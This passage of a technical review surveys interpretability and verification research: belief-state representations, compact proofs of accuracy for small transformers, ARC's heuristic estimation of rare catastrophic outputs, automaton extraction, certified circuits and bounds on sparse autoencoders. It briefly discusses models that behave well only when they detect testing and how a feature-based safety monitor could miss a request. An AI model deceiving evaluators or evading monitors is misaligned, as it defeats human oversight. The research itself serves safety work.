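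The theory predicts less about unfamiliar inputs. The first machine can never output 1, 1, 1, because at least one of any three consecutive digits is a fixed 0. If an observer saw that sequence anyway, the rule for updating beliefs would require dividing by zero, and the theory doesn't determine what a trained network would do.

Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so it is unclear whether the network uses the beliefs or updates them in the way the theory describes. Their experiments also used machines with only three to five states. For natural language, the full set of beliefs would need far more dimensions than a model has, so a model that tracks beliefs must compress them.

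### Separate parts

An observer can compress beliefs about several processes by tracking each one separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on five small hidden processes running in parallel. Two numbers can describe an observer's belief about each process, so tracking the processes separately takes ten dimensions, while tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The researchers encoded each combination of the five outputs as one of 432 tokens, with nothing in the tokens to indicate that they had parts.

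After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, whereas a representation of all the combinations would have needed 135. The directions for different processes were almost perpendicular, so changing one would hardly affect the others. Networks wide enough to hold all 242 dimensions gave similar results, so the transformer was not splitting the beliefs merely because it lacked space.

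When the processes are independent, splitting the beliefs loses nothing. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones so that splitting would reduce accuracy. A surprising token now casts doubt on the evidence about all five processes at once, so an ideal observer can no longer treat them separately. At every noise level, the networks' representations still settled into about ten dimensions early in training. With heavy noise, they later expanded into more dimensions, and the networks recovered the lost accuracy.

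Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in tendency to split the world into parts, and they offer this as a reason for optimism in reply to Kumar's group. Another possible explanation is that networks learn the largest and simplest patterns first, and in this experiment those belong to the separate processes. The result is almost the opposite of the skull network's fractured representation. Both networks are small, but their training data are very different. The transformer was trained on data in which the five processes repeatedly varied independently, while the skull network was trained on a single image, in which nothing varied. As with the taxi routes, the training data may matter more than the training method.

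Factoring should help with unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, but only if the network also handles how the parts interact. *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) measures the error caused by ignoring interactions. For example, early light suggests a different hour in summer than in winter, so an observer who updates beliefs about the hour and the season separately will misread it. Factorization regret is the gap between that observer's beliefs and those of an ideal observer who considers both together.

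In simulations, the gap grew as more variables interacted and as evidence accumulated. A fully trained recurrent network matched the ideal observer, but one with only its output layer trained did no better than the observer who ignores interactions. In some cases, more evidence made both the partly trained network and this observer more confident in a wrong answer. A factored representation can therefore mislead when the parts interact, even though it can be efficient when they are independent.

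Schwarcz also tested new combinations directly, reserving 10% of the variables for testing. The network had to learn how each variable interacts with others. A training episode could include at most one reserved variable, never as the one to be inferred, while test episodes contained only reserved variables. The network handled the new combinations only when the simulated world had enough variables. With too few, what it learned about the training variables did not transfer to the reserved ones. The network had considerable help, because it stored a separate description of each variable and was told which variables were relevant. A language model trained on ordinary text would have to learn both.

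## Can an explanation of the mechanism be turned into a proof?

Researchers have tested most of the explanations of small networks described so far by experimenting on samples or by running every possible input. A compact proof uses an explanation of how a network works to prove something about all its inputs, with far less computation than running each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), partly as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

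### A program and a theorem

A compact proof of accuracy consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a theorem that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Researchers prove the theorem once, then complete the proof for each network by running the program on it. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

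A program that always output 0 would satisfy such a theorem, but the bound would be useless. A program that ran the network on every input and counted the correct answers would give the exact accuracy, but this is feasible only for tiny networks. Compact proofs lie between these extremes, and the explanation helps determine which calculations to skip.

The method is sound even when the explanation is wrong for some network, because the program then outputs a low number but never a false one. In tests based on interventions, however, a badly chosen map can make a false explanation look correct. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN are also sound, but they don't use any account of what a particular network has learned.

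### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all for comparison. Each network has one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 parameters. They trained 151 such networks, with a mean accuracy of 99.92%.

The networks all work in much the same way. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input 5, 18, 7, 20, about 92% of the attention goes to 20. For 19, 19, 19, 20, only about 53% does, so inputs like this leave much less room for error. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but all four numbers are that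 small in only about one input in 7,000.

The first compact proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Ignoring order, if the network correctly outputs 50 for both (50, 12, 12, 20) and (50, 33, 33, 20), it must also output 50 for (50, 12, 33, 20), because that input is a blend of the two. The program therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This leaves on the order of 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴, so Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof. The program also assumes the least favourable order. It counts an input as correct only if all the simpler inputs that represent it are correct, which lowers the certified accuracy to 95.3%.

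The sub-cubic proof is shorter still. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so the program treats them as a group and assumes the network copies whichever one would reduce accuracy the most. The number of cases is now proportional to 64 squared, but the certified accuracy falls to 70.2%.

The bound would have been much lower if the program had added up worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose two effects on a score are y and z − y, where y is 0 or 10 and z is −1 or 1. Their sum is z, so the true minimum is −1, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −11, gives a bound of −11. The researchers avoid this by moving the average of one effect into the other. Averaged over z, the second effect is −y. Adding this to the first effect gives 0 and leaves z as the second, so the bound is exactly −1.

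| Proof | Operations | Mean certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified tables | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Simplified tables, with a cruder limit on what they leave out | 2²² | 0.0003% |

In the last two rows, the program replaces two tables of numbers derived from the weights with simpler patterns and bounds the error from what the patterns leave out. One table gives the attention scores, and the other the last number's direct effect on the output. The simplification saves no operations here, partly because the program still has to work through the table that describes copying. Gross and colleagues could not shorten that step, and they also had no explanation of how the weights implement the copying.

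They measured understanding by counting the quantities that a proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't determine them. A proof that runs the model on every input leaves 2³⁰ of these, one for each possible output on each input. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic proof about 2¹³. Across 102 versions of the proof, those with fewer unexplained quantities tended to be shorter.

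### How small errors compound

Every explanation of a network leaves out part of what the network computes. In these networks, each row of the table of attention scores is close to the same rising list, and this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. An experimenter would normally delete the remainder and check that accuracy hardly changes. A proof also has to cover any inputs for which the remainder might matter, so the program has to allow for the largest error that a remainder of that size could cause.

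A proof can handle one small remainder that the explanation leaves out. For one group of proofs, networks that fitted the single-pattern explanation more closely had higher certified accuracy, although the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation in that accuracy.

Several remainders are a much bigger problem. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. If the program multiplies them before simplifying, the error is small. Simplifying each matrix first would take less computation, but the error bound must then cover the case where the four errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the resulting accuracy bound was useless.

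The worst-case limit on a network's error can grow much faster with depth than the typical error. Suppose every neuron adds up 100 inputs, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1, and each input has an error of 0.001. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the neuron's error is typically about 0.001. If they all push the sum in the same direction, the neuron's error is 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01. After six such layers, the typical error is still about 0.001, but the worst-case limit is 1,000.

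The errors are extremely unlikely to line up in every layer, but a proof has to rule this out. A short argument that they don't would solve the problem, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no such argument exists in a form that people could understand. Their networks have only one layer, so the difficulty is likely to be much greater in a language model with dozens.

### Two explanations of the same network

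There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row has the same effect as a single shuffle. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles, with this rule for combining them, the group S₅. Several researchers have trained small networks to compute the combined shuffle from the original two, and two teams explained these networks differently. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded that the neurons respond to sets of shuffles, such as all those that move a certain card to a certain position, and that these responses narrow down the answer.

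In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both groups had missed. In the simplest case, the network uses five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each shuffle rearranges the points as it would rearrange the cards. The hidden neurons correspond to the 25 ordered pairs of points. If a network followed this pattern exactly, its scores would depend only on how each candidate answer differs from the correct one, so checking one input would be enough to verify all 14,400.

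Trained networks follow the pattern only approximately, so the proof works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run it on one input to find the margin by which the correct answer wins.
3. For each possible input, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

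The researchers trained 100 networks and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, while about half had a certified accuracy of zero. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run the network on every input. When they inspected the networks, the researchers found that the explanation didn't hold for 45 of the 100, for instance because some pairs of points had no neuron. The mean certified accuracy of the other 55 was 91.7%. A proof based on Stander and colleagues' sets certified 0% accuracy for every network.

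This is strong evidence for the new explanation where the proof succeeds, but weaker evidence against the old one, because researchers have to make choices when they turn an informal explanation into a program. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues accept that their version of the rival proof may have been too pessimistic. All their networks also had the patterns that both earlier groups had described in individual neurons, but the earlier explanations lacked a precise account of how the neurons combine.

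Interventions had been less helpful. Stander and colleagues had used them to support their explanation, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar results from a network for which that explanation can't be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat the dispute as an example of how hard it is to choose between theories, and consider compact proofs promising because they reward several qualities of a good explanation at once. A tight bound requires accuracy and a short proof requires simplicity, whereas an intervention doesn't measure simplicity at all. (Jaburi worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent endorsement.)

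### Rectangles under a curve

The Max-of-4 networks have no MLP layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* analyzes a 512-neuron MLP layer that doubles the angle in a network using the pizza algorithm. An exact formula gives the result as the area under a curve, and each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of this area.

The proof relies on the curve's slope never being steeper than 2. Each rectangle has the correct height at one point, so elsewhere its height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from that point. Adding up these limits gives a bound on the total error that holds for every input, and the computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

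The network uses four circles, and the certified limits on the error range from 48% to 70% of the average size of the correct result. The actual errors are 3% to 5%, so the limits are 11 to 16 times larger than the errors. The limits are still informative, since a layer that output nothing would have an error of 100%. They apply only to this step and don't show how many sums the network gets right.

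The proof is so loose mainly because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. The resulting errors partly cancel, but the researchers found no quick way to calculate how much. As with the attention scores, the network is accurate because of cancellation that the proof can't account for.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. They cite *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which proposes treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. In the six-layer example, this presumption gives an expected error of about 0.001, compared with a worst-case limit of 1,000.

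The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that also funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to use such estimates to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output only if three conditions are met, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that chance by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three chances separately would take about 3 million.

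The estimate can be badly wrong if the presumption is false. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Someone who noticed the connection could add it as a further argument and revise the estimate, whereas a proof never needs this kind of correction. Christiano, Neyman and Xu defined what such an estimator would do, but noted that no formal system existed for representing or checking the arguments.

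The method gives weaker guarantees, but *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that it could apply even to networks that have no compact explanation a person could follow. ARC expects that an explanation may be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable, and that an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate.

ARC also requires its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they don't assume untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, an initial analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. A sampling estimate of its average output would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2¹⁰⁰, or practically zero, until someone explained why the network outputs 1. Refusing to generalize from the tested inputs seems perverse for an ordinary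 program, but it makes more sense for a model that might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

In 2025 ARC adopted a benchmark called the matching sampling principle. It is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic method can estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does with the same compute. The method may use an explanation of the particular network, but the explanation's length must be at most proportional to the number of parameters. The method also has to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.

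### Random networks and trained ones

The clearest success so far is for MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) calculates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so one formula replaces thousands of samples. The method carries the averages and correlations of the activations from layer to layer, along with some higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a joint normal distribution.

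The tested networks had 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computing. With four, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. For polynomial activation functions, the researchers proved that the method's advantage grows in proportion to the network's width if the depth is fixed and the required error is small enough.

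The method is especially good at estimating rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples. Drawing that many samples would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Training makes the problem much harder, because it creates connections between weights that the presumption of independence misses. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the accuracy guarantees cover only random weights. In earlier work on transformers with one to four layers, estimates based on the model's internals did better than simple sampling for rare outputs but worse than the best other methods, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*.

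In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, many of which its own researchers could not explain. One family of recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time and update a small memory, finds the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
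| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood |

For a list of two, the task is to find the smaller number. The network decides by comparing a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second. In the regions where mistakes can happen, the two multipliers differ by about one part in 2,048. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

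ARC counts a network as fully understood only if the explanation relies on no more surprising facts than training could have selected for. The explanation of the 10-parameter network uses about 40 bits of such facts, where one bit is a yes-or-no check that could easily have come out the other way. Of these, 22 come from the multipliers in two regions being nearly equal, which training probably had to produce. Listing every case wouldn't count as understanding a deep network, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

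In the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. One keeps the largest number before the latest one, and others compare the latest number with the maximum of a list that leaves out one earlier entry. Most of the remaining neurons are densely connected and have no clear role. The researchers also used approximations without bounding the errors, which become more serious for the more complex neurons. So even a network this small has the compounding problem. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

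Another obstacle is that someone could deliberately hide a network's mechanism. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to record structure as training creates it, instead of searching for it afterwards. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. They have also spent little time on how to handle real-world inputs, which don't follow a known formula.

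In *returning to arc* (2026), ARC's executive director gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. The director also notes that no one can predict from GPT-5.6's mechanism how often it solves simple, randomly generated maths problems, although anyone can measure this by running the model.

### Extracting a program

Another response to the compounding problem is to convert the network into a program or a finite automaton and prove properties of the result. Automata are much easier to verify than networks because a computer can follow every transition and confirm that none leads to a forbidden state, which covers sequences of any length.

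In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted automata from recurrent networks using the L* algorithm. L* tests whether the network accepts particular sequences, groups sequences that seem to allow the same continuations, and makes each group a state, as in the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The researchers then compared the automaton with a simplified map of the network's activations. Where the two disagreed about a sequence, they ran the network on it to see which was wrong. The comparison revealed mistakes by networks that had scored very well on ordinary tests. But finding no further disagreements doesn't prove that the automaton and the network agree on every sequence.

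Eric Michaud and colleagues automated a similar process in 2024 and produced short Python programs. Their method looks for whole numbers or bits in a recurrent network's activations, then searches for formulas that describe how these change at each step. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. The networks were much smaller than Gross and colleagues' already tiny transformers.

Ordinary transformers are harder to convert because they don't summarise everything they have read in one state of fixed size. In 2023 Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen avoided this problem by restricting the transformer's design so that, once trained, it translates directly into a program. A proof about the program also applies to the network. They demonstrated the method on small tasks, such as sorting short lists and finding names in text.

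Without these restrictions, a proof about the program extracted from a transformer guarantees nothing about the transformer itself unless there is also a bound on how far the two can differ. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues calculated such a bound for their idealised network, but that network had only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the differences between the program and each layer could compound as any other unexplained error would.

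## Can a verifier certify that a simplified account matches the model?

A simplified account of a network may consist of a few of the network's own neurons or of a separate network trained to imitate it. Either can be run as a network, so a verifier can combine it with the original into one larger network. Both parts receive the same input, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. The verifier then bounds the difference over a whole region of inputs, using the same linear bounds and case splits as for any other specification.

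Suppose a model computes y = 2x + ReLU(x − 0.9) for x between 0 and 1, and a simplified account keeps only 2x. The two agree exactly at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so someone who tested only those points might conclude that the ReLU neuron does nothing. If a verifier bounds the two outputs separately, it finds that the model's lies between 0 and 2.1 and the account's between 0 and 2, which guarantees only that they differ by at most 2.1. If it instead bounds a combined network that subtracts the account's output from the model's, the two copies of 2x cancel and leave ReLU(x − 0.9). This certifies that the account's error is at most 0.1 everywhere in the region.

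### Circuits with a guarantee

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses this method to find circuits in image networks. A circuit here is a set of neurons or filters that reproduces the network's output near a few given images. A filter is a group of neurons that detects the same pattern at every position in the image. Later layers still need input from the components outside the circuit, so researchers patch those components with fixed values, usually zeros or averages.

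A circuit is input-robust if, with the components outside it held at fixed values such as zero, its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's for every input in the region. But zeros are an arbitrary choice, and those components may never all be zero in normal use. A circuit is patching-robust if its output on the original images stays within δ of the model's when the other components take any values that inputs in the region could give them. To check this, the verifier joins two copies of the network. The first runs in full on an input that varies over the region. The second runs only the circuit on the original image and takes its remaining activations from the first.

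The whole network is a perfect circuit for itself, so a useful circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ equal x₁, v₄ and v₅ equal x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components, which is x₂ because the equal pairs cancel. A circuit is faithful to this network if it outputs x₂ for every input.

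| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

In the second example, removing v₂ alone leaves x₁ XOR x₂, which is wrong, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is right. In the third, v₂ XOR v₄ gives x₂, and neither component is enough by itself. (The paper's own example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal consists of the first five components. But removing any one of them changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal too.)

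### When a greedy search works

A simple way to find a small circuit is to start with the whole network and try removing each component once, leaving it out if the rest is still faithful. On the XOR network, a search that works backwards from v₆ removes only v₆ and keeps the other five components, even though v₁ alone is a faithful circuit.

The search gets stuck because adding components can break a faithful circuit. For example, v₁ is faithful, but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Faithfulness is called monotonic if adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. In that case, one pass of the greedy search always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit, plus at least one extra component. When the search tested removing that extra component, the remaining components included the smaller circuit, so they were faithful by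 monotonicity. The search would therefore have removed the extra component, so it could not be in the final circuit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if three conditions hold:

1. The circuit must match the model for every input in the region, combined with every allowed patch.
2. The region that supplies the patches must contain the region of inputs.
3. If some components take certain values on one input in the patching region, and others take certain values on another, a single input in that region must be able to produce both sets of values at once.

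Once a component is added to the circuit, it computes its value from the actual input. Under these conditions, the smaller circuit has already passed with that value patched in, so adding the component can't cause a new error.

The third condition is hard to meet. If one neuron computes x and another computes 1 − x, each can be zero for some x between 0 and 1, but no x makes both zero. The theorem doesn't cover a network with such a pair, and neurons in trained networks are often related in this way.

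Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest, as v₂ and v₄ show. To find out how small a faithful circuit can be, the researchers look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks faithfulness. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does this is the smallest faithful circuit. Considering only blocking sets with up to three members gives a lower bound on its size. On a small network for handwritten digits, the greedy search sometimes found a circuit of this size, which proves under the same assumption that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

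### What certification costs

The main experiment compares two versions of the greedy search on four small vision networks. One tests each candidate circuit only on the given images, usually three of the same class. The other uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to certify the circuit for every input within a small distance of those images. Both versions patch with zeros, so the theorem about subset-minimal circuits doesn't apply to the results. The TaxiNet network predicts a control value for an aircraft from pictures of a runway.

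| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

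All the certified circuits hold across the region, because the search accepts only circuits that do. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, which is encouraging. Sampling scored low partly because it sampled so little. A search that also tested some altered images might have done better with a fraction of the verifier's computation, though without a guarantee.

The scores also depend heavily on the size of the region. On MNIST, halving the allowed change in each pixel from 0.01 to 0.005 raised the share of sampled circuits that held from 19.2% to 46.0%. At 0.05, none held, and the certified circuits grew to about 29 of the 34 neurons. A circuit that large explains very little, and the same is true of the TaxiNet circuits, which keep almost seven of the eight filters.

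A certified circuit could still give a different label from the model, because the tolerance for CIFAR-10 and MNIST allows the score for the correct class to differ by up to 2 and sets no limit on the other scores. Hadad and colleagues also tried a criterion closer to what most users would care about, in which the circuit must keep at least half of the model's original lead over the runner-up digit. Of the sampled MNIST circuits, 73% met this criterion across the region.

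Results for patching robustness were similar. Excluding the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time, 46% of circuits found with zeros and 33% of those found with averages passed on CIFAR-10. The certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters under a much stricter tolerance of 0.1. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the others, with 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20, so a guarantee doesn't always require a larger circuit.

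Faster verifiers would shorten each check, but finding a small circuit is itself hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that for MLPs, even with a single known input, it is NP-hard to decide whether some circuit with at most a given number of neurons reproduces the model's output. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow. For many versions of the problem, the paper also shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find something close to the smallest circuit.

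Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. A binary search puts the components in order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the search removes more components, and otherwise it puts some back. By halving the uncertain range each time, it finds a point where the circuit works but removing one more component breaks it. This takes about ten checks for a thousand components, whereas the greedy search takes a thousand. The result can still contain any number of useless components, because the search has identified only one that matters.

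Adolfi and colleagues also prove that questions about all possible inputs can be harder than questions about known ones. They think this helps explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on the inputs tested but not on others. Like the hardness results for verification, these theorems concern worst cases.

### Replacement networks for language models

The tracing of Claude's addition relied on a replacement network, which imitates the model imperfectly. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to prove how imperfect such networks can be. They study two common types, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream at one layer from a long list of features, few of which are active at once. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input in the same sparse way. Another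 language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

Ladner and Althoff call a replacement network δ-equivalent to the model over a region of activations if every coordinate of its output is within δ of the correct output throughout that region. For a transcoder, the correct output is the MLP layer's output, and for an autoencoder it is the residual stream itself. The verifier subtracts the correct output from the replacement's output and searches for the smallest δ it can prove, which is an upper bound on the worst-case error. The largest error found by a separate search is a lower bound. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the typical worst-case error under the mildest changes to a sentence is between 0.055 and 0.225.

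To define the region, the researchers took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with several meanings in each, and paraphrased the text before it. The mildest version replaced one word with a synonym, the next replaced every content word, and in the strongest a language model rephrased the sentence. They then recorded the activations at the chosen word for every paraphrase and drew the smallest box that contained them all.

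They first searched these boxes for points that would change the list of the 20 strongest features as much as possible. They measured the overlap between the original list and the new one as the number of features on both divided by the number on either, so two lists that share ten of their 20 features score 10/30, or 0.33. For the autoencoders of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the average overlap was 0.37 with the mildest paraphrases and 0.13 with the strongest. These were the lowest averages among the nine sets of replacement networks they tested across five models. GPT-2's transcoders averaged 0.79 and 0.54.

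Their leading example is a question about how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concern biology, including one for mould growth. The mildest paraphrases make changes like replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the box around them contains a point where all four biology features drop out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features could miss the request. But as with the safeNLP counterexamples, there may be no sentence that produces this point.

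The bound on δ matters because feature overlap alone can't show whether the imitation is good. Features may change because the model's own computation changed, and an autoencoder that always activated the same features would have perfect overlap but be useless. For GPT-2, both the proved bound and the worst error found by searching grow in later layers, so the increase isn't just due to a weakness in the verifier.

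Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, penalising the range of errors that the verifier could not exclude. The certified bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. However, the original bound was very high. In one set of results with the default settings, the median bound after retraining was still about 50, in boxes that typically extended only 0.7 from their centre. For a quarter of the sentences, it was above 870. Retraining also made the autoencoder less accurate on unaltered text. With every box shrunk to a radius of 0.01, the median bound was 30 for a retrained autoencoder and 11 for the original.

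The features themselves remained hard to certify. For each feature, the verifier calculates the highest and lowest strength it can have in the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest strength. Only two or three of the original top 20 passed this test. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model, which changes its next-word prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. That is probably part of the reason, but the boxes also contain points that no paraphrase produces, which makes the test harder to pass.

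None of this amounts to a guarantee for the whole language model. The researchers verified each layer separately, over a box built from samples, so a new paraphrase may fall outside it. A proof for the whole model would have to show that everything one layer can produce from its box lies inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this, and enlarging them would loosen the bounds. Even a perfectly accurate replacement network might have no feature for something dangerous that the model represents, so nobody reading the features would see it.

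### Do the steps work together?

An explanation can describe each step of a network well but fail when the steps run in sequence. If each of ten steps is wrong for 5% of inputs, and the errors fall on different inputs, the whole explanation is wrong for half of all inputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms for testing this by measurement instead of proof.

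The explanation takes the form of a program that works with symbols, so the researchers need one function to translate the network's activations into symbols and another to translate them back. They then make four comparisons:

- **Component equivalence:** give one step of the program the network's actual state, and compare the result with the network's next state.
- **Prefix equivalence:** run the program from the beginning up to that step, and compare its state with the network's.
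- **Component replaceability:** replace one step of the network with the program's version, and check whether the final answer changes.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replace everything up to that step, and check the final answer again.

In practice, causal abstraction usually checks only whether swaps have the predicted effect on the output. The two equivalence axioms also compare the internal states directly.

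Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, an easier relative of 3SAT whose clauses each join two variables or their negations. The network takes ten clauses with up to five variables and outputs whether some choice of values makes them all true, with 99.76% accuracy. Efficient methods for 2-SAT exist, but this network seems to use brute force. The first layer collects the two parts of each clause at one position. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular choices of values satisfy, and together they cover all 32 possible choices. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network outputs "satisfiable".

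Ignoring order within each clause, the program's list of clauses matched the first layer's on every test formula. Replacing that layer with the program's version still changed the final answer for about 4% of formulas, so the activations contain useful information that the list leaves out.

The researchers compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if at least one choice from a certain set satisfies the formula. The detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent a neuron being less active when a particular choice satisfies the formula.

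| Test | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state of the 34 neurons is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer changes after replacement | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Each figure is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The simple description predicts what the neurons do much less accurately but preserves the answer better, so someone who tested only outputs would have preferred it.

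The result also depends on the translation back into activations. The researchers counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but had to set active neurons to 2 when they put the program's results into the network. Without this amplification, the final answer changed for 13% of formulas with the simple description and 25% with the trees. The axioms don't limit how complicated the translations can be, so an elaborate translation could perform computation that is then attributed to the network, much as an unrestricted alignment map can.

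This evidence is weaker than a certified circuit for any single formula, because a measured error rate doesn't rule out rare failures. But it covers much more, since the tests apply to the whole network and to random formulas of the kind it was trained on, while each of Hadad and colleagues' certificates covers inputs near a few images.

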